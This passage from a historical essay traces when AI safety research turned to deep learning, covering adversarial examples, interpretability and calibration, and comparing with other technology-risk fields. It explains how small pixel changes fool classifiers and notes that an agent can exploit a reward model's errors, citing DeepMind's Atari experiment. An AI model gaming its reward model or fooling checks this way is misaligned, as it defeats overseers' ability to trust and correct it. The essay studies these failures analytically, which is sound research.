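Here $J$ is the network's error, and $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction to change each pixel to increase that error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces an example in which changing the pixels this way changed a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

A network misclassified 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could see the changes but still read the digits. Training on altered digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%, although the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they performed well on ordinary pictures without having learned the concepts behind the labels.

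Researchers are still working on adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing them and cites a decade of later attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

### Looking inside networks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus investigated why networks like AlexNet worked so well. They ran a picture through such a network, kept the output of one unit in a layer and set the others in that layer to zero. Then they worked backwards through the layers to reconstruct the pattern that had activated the unit. Early layers responded to corners and colours, and later ones to dogs' faces or whole objects. The pictures that most strongly activated one group of units seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that these units were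 responding to grass in the background.

They also slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the network's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network classified the picture as "tennis ball". This showed that the network was using the dog itself and not just its surroundings.

Their reconstructions also revealed faults in AlexNet. Its first layer, for example, picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. They changed the layer to examine smaller patches of the picture at closer intervals, which reduced the share of pictures for which all five of the network's guesses were wrong from 18.1% to 16.5%.

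A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, mapped the pixels that most affected a network's answer. They used these maps to locate objects in a contest and had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, but their network had learned only from labels, without any information about where the objects were. The maps, which can help explain a network, and the fast gradient sign method, which can fool one, both depend on calculating how the output changes with each pixel.

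It was unclear how much these pictures explained. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units seemed just as meaningful as single units, which cast doubt on inspecting units one at a time. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) criticised visualisation because it usually relies on researchers' subjective reading of the images.

Zeiler and Fergus's paper became the standard early reference on interpretability. It had more than twice as many citations as any other paper in the interpretability research that Toner and Acharya mapped. The networks it examined are now mainly of historical interest, but interpretability has become one of the largest topics in AI safety.

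### Knowing when a network may be wrong

A network can also give a confident answer when it should ask for help. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network trained on digits on 10,000 images of random noise. It classified 98% of them as some digit with a probability above one half.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed how to measure a network's uncertainty with little computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units to keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Engineers normally stop using it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani kept using it, ran the same input through the network many times, and measured how much the outputs varied. They also proved that this method approximates a known statistical model of uncertainty.

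Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on 12 pictures of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. Across 100 runs, its outputs for the two pictures it classified as 5 varied widely, so it would have been sensible to have a person label them. They suggested using such variation as a warning in post offices and nuclear power plants.

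Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied whether networks' stated confidence matched their accuracy. If a network gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. They sorted $n$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_i) - \text{confidence}(B_i)\big|$$

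On a set of small images in 100 categories, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.85 percentage points for an older network and 16.53 for a modern one with 110 layers. The modern network was more accurate but overconfident. One likely reason is that a large network can learn to classify almost all its training examples correctly, and further training can then still reduce the training loss by making the network more confident.

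The remedy, "temperature scaling", divides the network's scores by one number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 give the top answer a probability of 94%. Dividing them by a $T$ of 2 lowers that to 74% without changing the order of the answers. Choosing $T$ on held-out examples reduced the modern network's gap from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Temperature scaling is still used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective way to correct confidence after training, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) studies its mathematical properties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* wrongly implies that Guo and colleagues tested transformers. They tested older designs, and the transformer paper came out in the same month as theirs.

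Guo and colleagues assumed that new inputs would resemble earlier ones, so their method offers no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already proposed a simple way to detect inputs unlike a network's training data in 2016, using the network's confidence scores. But networks can give confident answers to random noise, so confidence scores alone can miss unfamiliar inputs.

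### Proving that small changes are harmless

A failed attack does not prove that a network is safe, so Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the eight limits gives a limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. A small limit would have guaranteed that tiny changes to the input were harmless, but this one is too large to guarantee much.

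Formal verification aims for a more exact answer by checking every possible input within a given range. This is difficult because many units either pass on a positive result or change a negative one to zero. Even the small digit networks would have $2^{200}$ combinations of these two behaviors to consider if their 200 hidden units worked this way.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver for verifying deep networks. An SMT solver determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The conditions might describe a network, a small range of changes to a picture and a wrong answer. If no values satisfy them all, no change in that range can make the network give that answer. Researchers studying adversarial examples soon noticed Reluplex, and *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) cites it together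 with papers on attacks and defences.

### The 15-month lag

The table counts calendar months from the ImageNet deadline in September 2012.

| Work | Date | Months from AlexNet | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | November 2013 | 14 | Understand networks and improve them |
| Szegedy and colleagues | December 2013 | 15 | Understand what networks learn |
| Simonyan and colleagues | December 2013 | 15 | See what networks learn about each category |
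| Goodfellow and colleagues | December 2014 | 27 | Explain adversarial examples and improve training |
| Gal and Ghahramani | June 2015 | 33 | Measure uncertainty cheaply |
| Guo and colleagues | June 2017 | 57 | Make confidence reliable enough for uses such as driving and medicine |

Research on adversarial examples has the clearest start date. Zeiler and Fergus published a paper on visualising networks a month earlier, but they cited work on the subject from 2009, so that line of research was not a response to AlexNet.

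Including this work would probably do much less to shorten the lag before neural networks made up half of safety research. Toner and Acharya found almost no robustness papers before 2014, while papers on how robots learn what people want were already appearing steadily. Even under this broad definition, neural networks may not have reached that share until the second half of the decade.

### When the AI risk community took it up

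MIRI's agenda, which does not mention neural networks, came out in December 2014, the same month as Goodfellow and colleagues' paper. Adversarial examples would have been good evidence that real networks could learn the wrong concept, a problem the agenda illustrated with the example of the smiling dolls. Russell and his co-authors cited research on neural networks in 2015, but none of it was more recent than 2010.

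The earliest clear sign of interest is the Future of Life Institute's July 2015 grant for Fuxin Li's project on convolutional networks, made 19 months after Szegedy and colleagues' paper. Li was a machine learning researcher, so the grant shows interest from a funder concerned about AI risk, but not that anyone in the community had changed their own research. In June 2016, the same grant program supported a workshop where participants discussed how to defend classifiers against attacks. By September 2018, researchers at DeepMind were listing adversarial inputs among the problems for safety research to address.

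The two literatures were slow to merge. The citation map that Toner and Acharya used placed *Concrete Problems* in a group of works on the future of AI, including books by Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and placed papers on adversarial examples in a separate group. This suggests that the two sets of papers mostly had different readers. However, the map put each paper in only one group, so there could be many papers that cited both sets which it did not show.

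### Whether it counts as safety research

The main argument for counting this work as safety research is that the same problems later appeared in safety agendas. For example, a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory chemicals in an office has failed to detect that its surroundings are unfamiliar, which is the problem Hendrycks and Gimpel worked on. Toner and Acharya treat the papers on adversarial examples and visualisation as foundations of two of their three areas of safety research. However, they took those areas from descriptions by DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, one of which dates from 2018. Their classification is better evidence of what safety researchers later found useful than of what anyone considered safety research in 2013.

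Critics of this broad definition can point out that the researchers had aims that did not require any concern about catastrophe. Szegedy and colleagues presented adversarial examples as a puzzle about how networks generalise, and both their team and Goodfellow's used such examples to make classifiers more accurate. Gal and Ghahramani used their uncertainty estimates to help a reinforcement learner reach a given reward in 25 rounds of training instead of 175. Toner and Acharya suggest that some European interpretability research may have been a response to a 2016 privacy law that might require companies to explain automated decisions.

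The AI risk community also worried about a different kind of danger, that capable agents would pursue the wrong goal without any attacker, whereas an adversarial example comes from someone outside the system who wants it to fail. An image classifier has no goals and cannot resist correction. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of research on adversarial examples may have drawn attention away from related problems.

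But the difference is smaller when one neural network rates another's behaviour. An agent trained to get high ratings from a reward model can find behaviour that the model wrongly rates highly. The agent then exploits the model's errors as an attacker would, although nobody intended it to, as happened in DeepMind's Atari experiment with a frozen reward model. The mathematics of adversarial examples therefore applied to a central worry of the AI risk community, even though its discoverers were thinking about classifiers.

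This work should count as research on dangerous failures of neural networks, so 15 months is a reasonable estimate of how long it took anyone to start studying them. It should not count as a response by the AI risk community, which had almost no part in it. Soares and Fallenstein preferred problems that mainstream researchers would not solve anyway, so they could reasonably have left adversarial examples to others. They had less reason to ignore what adversarial examples implied for agents that learn their goals from data, because hardly anyone else was likely to work on that in 2014.

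## How long mainstream AI took to adopt deep learning

The first known grants came 33 months after AlexNet, and whether that was slow depends partly on how long other AI researchers took to adopt deep learning. Computer vision researchers mostly switched to neural networks within about a year of AlexNet. Language researchers took several years. Neural networks may still have made up less than half of all AI work in 2018.

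### Neural networks before AlexNet

Neural networks had gone in and out of favour since the 1950s. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early image-recognition machine, had a single layer of 512 adjustable weights. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that single-layer networks could recognise only a limited range of patterns. By the 1980s, AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks, according to *Between the Booms*, a history of AI in Communications of the ACM.

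Interest in neural networks revived after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical way to train networks with several layers. Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, and a commercial cheque-reading machine used the technology from 1996. But most of the revival took place outside the leading AI departments. The standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, covered neural networks in one of its 27 chapters. Much of the later development came from groups in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano.

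Through the 1990s and 2000s, other methods of learning from data were at least as popular as neural networks. These included Bayesian networks, which update probabilities as evidence comes in, and support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible gap. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) counted how often abstracts in the AI section of arXiv mentioned each method, and found that none became dominant until after 2012.

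*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) seems to contradict this. It covers 106,278 publications that used terms such as "artificial neural network" and 65,522 that used terms from rule-based AI, such as "expert system", and compares how many in each group had been cited. Neural networks were clearly ahead from the mid-1990s. However, the comparison left out Bayesian networks and support vector machines, which were the main competitors by then. The search also covered every science, so it would have picked up papers by engineers who used a small network as a tool. By the mid-1990s, neural networks had overtaken expert systems but not the rest of machine learning. Treating the mid-1990s as the date when AI adopted neural networks would wrongly put safety research more than 20 years behind.

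### Computer vision and speech

The ImageNet contest provides the clearest record of computer vision's move to deep learning. The winners in 2010 and 2011 combined hand-designed descriptions of images with support vector machines. AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, won in 2012. The vast majority of entries used such networks in 2013, and almost all of the 36 teams did in 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' review of the contest.

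The change was painful for some researchers. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that leading figures at the 2012 workshop in Florence objected that such a network could not work. The researcher said that about ten years of refinement had been "more or less thrown out the window". The interview took place more than five years later, and the figures the researcher gave, including AlexNet's error rate, are slightly off.

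The contest probably makes vision researchers look quicker to adopt deep learning than they were. Teams entered to win, and after 2012 a team that still preferred hand-designed features had little reason to take part. Researchers who never entered could have kept using older methods for longer, so 2013 is an early date for the field as a whole.

Speech recognition moved to deep learning even earlier, between about 2009 and 2012. For decades it had relied on hidden Markov models, which use the probability that one word follows another to guess what a speaker said. IBM had such a system working with a 5,000-word vocabulary by 1984, and Apple's Siri used the same basic approach when it came to the iPhone in 2011. Researchers were already moving to deep networks by then, so a lag counted from AlexNet would be negative for speech. Anyone following speech research closely had evidence before AlexNet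 that deep learning worked.

### Language processing

Researchers working on written language were sceptical of neural networks until 2008, when Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston showed that one network could handle several language tasks. This account comes from *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja et al., 2023), as summarised in *AnthroScore* (2024). Gururaja and colleagues asked people in the field which papers had been influential, then counted how often those were cited among 77,235 papers.

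Three releases then sped up the change. Word2vec came out in 2013 and represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. Sequence-to-sequence networks followed in 2014. They turn one string of words into another, such as its translation. In 2015 Google released TensorFlow, free software for building neural networks. The first large pretrained language models appeared in 2018.

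*Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Young, Hazarika and colleagues, 2017) explains that word2vec's neural network has a single hidden layer, so word2vec may not count as deep learning. If it does, language researchers adopted deep learning about a year earlier than if it doesn't. The paper also tracked the percentage of deep learning papers at four leading language conferences over six years. Nearly five years after AlexNet, it still described the field as "increasingly focusing" on deep learning.

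Word counts suggest that neural networks became the leading topic in 2015. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) compares the most frequent words in abstracts from several conferences, using papers that are also on arXiv. At ACL, the main conference on natural language processing, popular topics in 2011 included spam detection and opinion analysis. By 2015, terms for neural models were the most frequent. At AAAI, a broad AI conference, methods related to support vector machines were prominent in 2012, and neural networks were prominent in 2016.

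The most frequent topic can still appear in well under half the papers. Researchers who used neural networks may also have been more likely to post their papers on arXiv, which would make the shift look earlier than it was. Neural networks therefore probably reached half of language research between 2015 and 2018.

### Reinforcement learning and robotics

DQN, the first prominent deep reinforcement learning system, came 14 months after AlexNet. Hao found that mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly in the few years before 2019, and credited AlphaGo for the rise. Her article dates AlphaGo's victory over the world champion to October 2015, but the match against Lee Sedol was in March 2016. Her count shows how popular reinforcement learning became among machine learning researchers, but not what share of reinforcement learning papers used deep networks.

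Robotics is harder to date. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) grouped the topics of 257,000 AI papers into themes for each five-year period. Its robotics theme already included neural networks in 2005–09, before deep learning became popular. Engineers had long used small networks to control machines, so these papers are poor evidence of when robotics turned to deep learning. The theme doesn't appear after 2009, which may only mean that the software merged it with another.

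### AI as a whole

Belfiore and colleagues also classified each theme by how closely its topics were connected to one another and to other themes. Deep learning first appeared in 2010–14 as a "niche" theme, meaning that a small group had developed it in depth but it had few connections to the rest of AI. In 2015–19 it was a "motor" theme, well developed and central. Their sample may exaggerate the change a little, because "deep learning" was one of the four phrases they used to find papers.

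Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, measured deep learning's share of papers directly. They used a program that groups words that tend to occur together to identify 28 topics in about 134,000 papers, mostly in computer science. Two of the topics concerned deep learning, and a paper counted as deep learning if it contained enough of the words in either. By this measure, deep learning rose from 3% of papers before 2012 to 15% afterwards. These figures are averages over several years, so they don't show exactly when the change happened. It would also be unreasonable to expect deep learning to reach half of these papers, since many computer scientists work on subjects such as programming languages that have little use for machine learning.

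Hao's count covers only the AI section of arXiv, where half is a more reasonable target. The labels on her chart stop at 40%, so neural networks probably appeared in fewer than half of the abstracts even in 2018. Her count understates how far deep learning had spread, because many deep learning papers were in other sections. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by the same team as *Deep learning, deep change?*, found that the topics most typical of the AI section tended to concern symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. These topics were losing ground to computer vision and language.

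### The relative lag

The relative lag (safety research's lag minus mainstream AI's) normally doesn't depend on which milestone one starts from, but it does under a strict onset measure. Mainstream AI never stopped working on neural networks, so it already had such projects at every milestone and its onset lag is always zero. The relative lag therefore equals safety research's entire lag, which is 33 months from AlexNet and 18 months from DQN.

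A more informative measure is when each field first produced prominent deep learning work after AlexNet. For safety research, the table uses the first known grants (July 2015) and the experiment on learning from human preferences (June 2017).

| Comparison field | First prominent work after AlexNet | Relative lag to the grants | Relative lag to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Zeiler and Fergus, November 2013 | 20 months | 43 months |
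| Reinforcement learning | DQN, December 2013 | 18 months | 42 months |
| Language | Sequence-to-sequence networks, 2014 | About 1 year | About 3 years |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because a grant funds future work, while the other fields' dates are for finished work. On that basis, safety research was three to three and a half years behind each of the other fields. Part of this gap is due to the safety field's small size.

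Measuring by share avoids that problem, but the date when neural networks reached half of safety research is uncertain. Only 3 of the 37 projects funded in July 2015 were about neural networks, so the share is unlikely to have reached half before 2016. By 2020, neural networks probably accounted for more than half of the safety papers at machine learning conferences. The table uses 2016 and 2020 as the earliest and latest dates, and a negative number means safety research was ahead.

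| Comparison | Year neural networks reached half | Relative lag if safety reached half in 2016 | Relative lag if safety reached half in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest entries | 2013 | 3 years | 7 years |
| Language research | 2015 to 2018 | −2 to 1 years | 2 to 5 years |
| AI section of arXiv | After 2018 | Below −2 years | Below 2 years |

At the middle of each range, the relative lag is five years against vision and about a year and a half against language. Safety research therefore looks very slow compared with vision but fairly ordinary compared with language. The AI risk community probably turned to neural networks later than authors at machine learning conferences did, so its own lag could be longer than the last column suggests.

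Language research is in one respect a better comparison for safety research than vision is, because researchers in both fields had to decide whether a success with photographs mattered for their work. For vision researchers, AlexNet's success was at their own task, in a contest that many of them followed.

### Whether mainstream AI is a fair baseline

Critics can argue that safety researchers should have been faster than everyone else to adopt deep learning, because they had less to do. A vision researcher who switched in 2013 had to give up years of work on hand-designed features and learn to train large networks on graphics processors. A safety researcher only had to notice that deep learning worked and ask what might go wrong with it. Reading the AlexNet and DQN papers would have been enough to start.

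This argument is stronger for written work than for experiments. MIRI's agenda of December 2014 could have discussed neural networks without anyone at MIRI training one. Experiments required the same skills that vision researchers had to learn, and few people in the AI risk community had them. The leading neural network groups were also in cities where the community had no institute. The first safety experiments on neural networks came after organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI had brought safety researchers and neural network researchers together.

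Critics can also point out that the AI risk community claimed to look further ahead than other researchers. Vision researchers could reasonably wait until a new method recognised objects better than existing ones. People who warned about machines decades away were supposed to notice important changes before the evidence was overwhelming. By this standard, it would be disappointing even if they had adopted deep learning at the same time as mainstream researchers.

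Defenders of safety researchers can reply that most of the experts they could have asked doubted deep learning. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that anyone who predicted deep learning's fame in 2011 would have seemed to be smoking "something really strong." He also said that researchers who trained systems on labelled examples used to make fun of those who worked on reinforcement learning. An outsider who trusted the majority of experts in 2012 would have had little reason to bet on neural networks.

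That excuse lasted longer in some areas than in others. After the 2013 contest, vision experts could hardly doubt that deep networks recognised objects well, and by 2015 neural models were the leading topic at the main language conference. But many experts still doubted that deep learning would lead to much more general AI. As late as January 2019, Domingos suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end. GPT-2 came out three weeks later, and neural networks have dominated AI since. Safety researchers could therefore cite respected experts for treating deep learning as a passing method well after they had lost any excuse for ignoring it. But Christiano's 2016 argument for studying existing methods didn't depend on these experts being wrong.

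Another objection is that mainstream AI's speed may have had little to do with good judgement. Researchers have strong incentives to work on a dominant method because it can bring them good results, funding and jobs, even when the field would benefit from continued work on alternatives. *A narrowing of AI research?* raises this concern about deep learning and reports that the diversity of AI research had stagnated. If mainstream AI moved too quickly, safety research isn't necessarily at fault for moving more slowly. But safety researchers were trying to make advanced AI safe, so they had to study the methods that engineers were likely to use, whether or not those engineers had chosen wisely.

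Mainstream AI also gained many new researchers. *A narrowing of AI research?* reports that 94% of the AI papers on arXiv up to August 2020 date from after 2012. Much of the field's shift to neural networks could therefore have come from new researchers rather than from established ones switching methods.

Speech and language research gives more direct evidence of this. *NLP4NLP+5* (Mariani, Francopoulo and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 conferences and journals and found that the number of people publishing in them each year doubled from 6,562 in 2015 to 13,299 in 2020. The proportion who had not published in any of them before rose from about 32% in 2011 to 43% in 2020. Of the ten most productive authors up to 2015, only two were among the twelve most productive in the next five years.

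These figures don't show how many established researchers switched to neural networks, but they suggest that mainstream AI moved quickly in large part because it recruited new people, which MIRI could barely afford to do in 2013. A fairer test would compare how soon people already working in each field in 2012 changed their research. If established language researchers took as long as Yudkowsky's colleagues, the criticism that AI safety research was slow would be much weaker.

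## How fast other risk fields responded to new technologies

People who study the risks of other technologies are a closer comparison for AI safety researchers than mainstream AI researchers are. Like AI safety researchers, they had to notice a laboratory result, decide that it mattered and start work on it. Mainstream AI researchers took up neural networks because the networks worked, and had no particular reason to ask whether they were dangerous.

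The table compares AI safety with five other cases. Recombinant DNA joins genes from different species. CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, which makes genes much easier to edit. Carbon nanotubes are hollow carbon fibres a few billionths of a metre wide. ARPANET, a network the US Defense Department built, was the forerunner of the internet. The intervals in brackets are measured from the enabling result, and a minus sign means the event came before it.

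| Field | Enabling result | First known warning | First organised response | First standing body or official rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Hybrid DNA molecule, October 1971 | June 1971 (−4 months) | First Asilomar conference, January 1973 (15 months) | Advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health, October 1974 (3 years) |
| CRISPR | Published method, June 2012 | Napa meeting, January 2015 (31 months) | International summit, December 2015 (42 months) | No clear date |
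| Carbon nanotubes | Discovery, 1991 | Letter to *Nature*, 1992 (1 year) | Nanotoxicology, 2004 (13 years) | US regulator's notice, October 2008 (17 years) |
| Computer networks | ARPANET, late 1960s | No clear date | Emergency response team, November 1988 (about 20 years) | The same team |
| Nuclear weapons | Fission, late 1938 | Secret patent, 1934 (−4 years) | Secrecy campaign, 1939 (about a year or less) | No clear date |
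| AI safety | AlexNet, October 2012 | Around 2000 (−12 years) | First grants for work on neural networks, July 2015 (33 months) | Berkeley's CHAI, August 2016 (46 months) |

AI safety had the third-fastest organised response of the six. That ranking is fragile because the responses were of different kinds. Scientists can arrange a conference faster than they can design and fund a research project, and the emergency response team coordinated repairs more than it did research.

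Here too, the response time depends on which enabling result is chosen. Most histories of recombinant DNA emphasise March 1973, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer got bacteria to copy DNA that they had joined in the laboratory. The first Asilomar conference took place two months before that, so it cannot be counted as a response to their result.

### Warnings from inside the laboratory

The alarm over recombinant DNA came early because a student talked about an experiment before doing it. In December 1970, Janet Mertz joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford and began preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She mentioned the plan on a summer course in June 1971. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer gene through the population, so he contacted Berg and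 insisted that the experiment stop (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

Nobody had yet made the hybrid molecule. Berg's colleague David Jackson made it that October. Berg had at first seen no real danger, but he suspended the work in the winter. Mertz then found a much simpler way of joining DNA. At a meeting in August 1972, someone asked whether she had put her hybrids into *E. coli*, and she replied that she had sterilised them instead.

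Word spread quickly. *E. coli* and SV40 came up again at a summer school in Sicily in July and August 1971, where about eighty scientists sat up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. At the first Asilomar conference in January 1973, scientists discussed the safety of work with tumour viruses. Berg also started a small study of his own staff and found that all of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant they had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

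After Cohen and Boyer's success, the chairs of a June 1973 conference wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for an expert panel. The panel met in April 1974, and that July its members published a letter asking scientists to hold off on certain experiments. The better-known second Asilomar conference followed in February 1975.

AI safety researchers had no equivalent of Mertz's summer course. They mostly learned of AlexNet and DQN from finished papers, so they could not have objected or proposed a test at the planning stage. This difference in access probably explains some of the gap between 15 months and 33 months.

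Insiders don't always respond quickly, though. *Trust in Science* says the debates over recombinant DNA and CRISPR followed the same course: informal talks among scientists, then a published call for a ban on some uses, then a larger conference. Yet the talks on CRISPR came almost three years after the method. One reason may be that the main worry was about editing human embryos, which would pass the changes on to later generations, and the 2012 experiments didn't involve embryos. Defenders of AI safety researchers similarly point out that AlexNet had no goals.

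Insiders also have an interest in taking the risks they judge. At the first Asilomar conference, a Yale researcher suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting for progress against cancer. Stanford filed a patent on recombinant DNA methods in November 1974, while scientists were still observing the pause. Commercial races to clone genes followed the second conference, and the team that cloned insulin at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules that came out of it.

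Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicists who built the bomb examined an even larger risk, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. One of their leaders, Arthur Compton, was apparently prepared to accept a chance of three in a million, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. A small number of scientists and officials probably made the decision. The public heard nothing about it for years, and no outsider could check the physicists' answer.

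### Responses to harm

The quickest response in any of these cases followed actual damage. In early November 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, later called the Morris worm, disabled about 6,000 computers across the United States, according to Claims Journal (2015). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that the internet then had about 60,000 connected computers, so the worm reached roughly one in ten.

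According to FIRST, an association of computer emergency teams, people fought the worm in isolation, duplicated one another's work and produced conflicting solutions. Six days after the attack, two officials at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, sent its head a memo proposing a permanent team. On 14 November, 12 days after the attack, DARPA's deputy director for research and the head of a software institute in Pittsburgh agreed to start one there. Communications of the ACM gives that as the team's founding date, but DARPA didn't announce the team until 6 December, 34 days after the attack. The Department of Energy and the military soon set up teams as well.

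The delay was between 12 and 34 days if measured from the worm, and about twenty years if measured from ARPANET. The 12 days are not directly comparable with AI safety's 33 months, because the first was a response to an accident and the second a response to a scientific result.

The history of carbon nanotubes shows both kinds of delay. Rejeski, in *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, traces the first warning to Gerald Coles, a workplace health specialist who wrote to *Nature* in 1992 about the risks of very thin artificial fibres. In 1998 the journalist Robert Service asked in *Science* whether nanotubes were the next asbestos. Several scientists in the field, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, played down the worry, and the government spent little on finding out who was right. In 2008, researchers reported that nanotubes could damage the lungs as asbestos does. That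 October, a few months after this evidence and sixteen years after Coles's letter, the US Environmental Protection Agency published a notice on the legal status of nanotubes, and it then began to enforce reviews before manufacture.

Between 2012 and 2021, AI safety had no accident like the worm to focus attention. Its researchers also could not have planned to wait for one, because they worried about a catastrophe that might leave nobody able to respond. Their problem was closer to the one Coles faced in 1992, when there was a plausible mechanism for harm but there were no victims.

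### Fields older than the technology

AI safety differs from most of these cases because the AI risk community had existed for more than a decade before AlexNet and had to change direction. The group that worried about recombinant DNA, by contrast, formed in response to the technology. The criticism that AI safety was late is mostly about its change of direction, so the best comparisons are with fields that already existed when a new technology reached them.

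By the 1990s, toxicologists who studied inhaled particles had long experience with harmful dusts, and some were studying the ultrafine particles in polluted air. *A short history of the toxicology of inhaled particles* describes how European researchers, including one of its authors, set out a programme for "nanotoxicology" in a 2004 editorial. They drew on what they already knew, for instance that a particle's surface area and reactivity affect how toxic it is. *Two Decades of Nanotoxicology* also dates the field's first decade from 2004.

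These toxicologists had suitable methods, an obvious precedent in asbestos and a published warning from 1992, but they still took 13 years from the discovery of nanotubes to announce a new field. Established researchers also changed their work at MIRI, which announced its machine learning programme 43 months after AlexNet. The AI risk community was quick by comparison, even though its change was harder because few of its members had ever trained a neural network.

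However, toxicologists who turned to nanotechnology in 2004 have a good defence, because they started before most of the exposure, even though they were late relative to the discovery. Rejeski separates three delays: from invention to market, from market to an understanding of the risks, and from that understanding to attempts at managing them. In nanotechnology the first delay alone was 10 to 12 years. Manufacturers sold only about 50 products that they described as nanotechnology in 2005, but over 1,000 by August 2009. Safety researchers who started on neural networks in 2015 can make the same defence about language models. Both defences assume that the early years were of little use for research, but Coles had already named the question to study for nanotubes in 1992.

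Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, changed direction much faster. He patented the idea in 1934 and saw that it could produce a bomb. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, most other scientists took little interest for at least five years, partly because the physics was speculative. The discovery of fission in late 1938 made a chain reaction plausible. During 1939 Szilárd and his allies began persuading physicists and journal editors to withhold sensitive results, and in August he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a German bomb.

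Critics of the AI risk community could fairly cite Szilárd to show what a prepared person can do within months. But fission supplied what his theory lacked, so he hardly needed to reconsider the theory. AlexNet filled no such gap in the theory of ideal agents, and someone who believed that theory could look at an image classifier without recognising it as the start of what they feared. A slow response to DQN is harder to excuse on these grounds, since DQN learned to maximise a reward.

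Szilárd's record also shows that a fast response can fail, and that it can make a danger worse if it addresses the wrong threat. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, concludes that his secret patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention, although his later efforts at secrecy were more successful. The letter to Roosevelt urged the United States to pursue the weapon before Germany did. *Are you really in a race?* notes that Hitler decided against an atomic programme in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago.

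Biosecurity, the effort to prevent the deliberate spread of disease, would be another useful case. Its researchers were concerned with dangerous microbes before companies began making DNA to order, and then had to consider whether customers could use that DNA to build a pathogen. *Synthetic Genomics and Synthetic Biology Applications Between Hopes and Concerns* lists proposals to screen orders and equipment. It is hard to choose a date from which to measure the field's response, because DNA synthesis improved gradually, without a single turning point like AlexNet.

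The same review mentions a reason for an established field not to move too far toward a new technology. Some assessments found that terrorists might do better with simpler methods than with synthetic biology. If so, biosecurity researchers would have been wrong to abandon the older threats. MIRI's researchers made a similar bet when they kept working on agent foundations. This was reasonable as long as they had grounds to think deep learning might not lead to advanced AI, but those grounds weakened with each milestone.

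In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which did not yet exist, could break widely used forms of encryption. Cryptographers held the first PQCrypto conference, on cryptography that would withstand such a machine, 12 years later, in 2006. Individual cryptographers may well have started work on the problem earlier.

An older field can start with trained people and tested methods, but it also tends to keep studying what it already knows. Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, checked which chemicals appeared in 119,636 articles from 78 environmental journals between 2000 and 2009. The 20 most studied were familiar ones, such as metals and benzene. Each appeared in 2,000 to 10,000 articles during the decade, about as many as in all the years before 2000. Environmental researchers were adding to what they knew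 about old hazards when many other chemicals needed attention.

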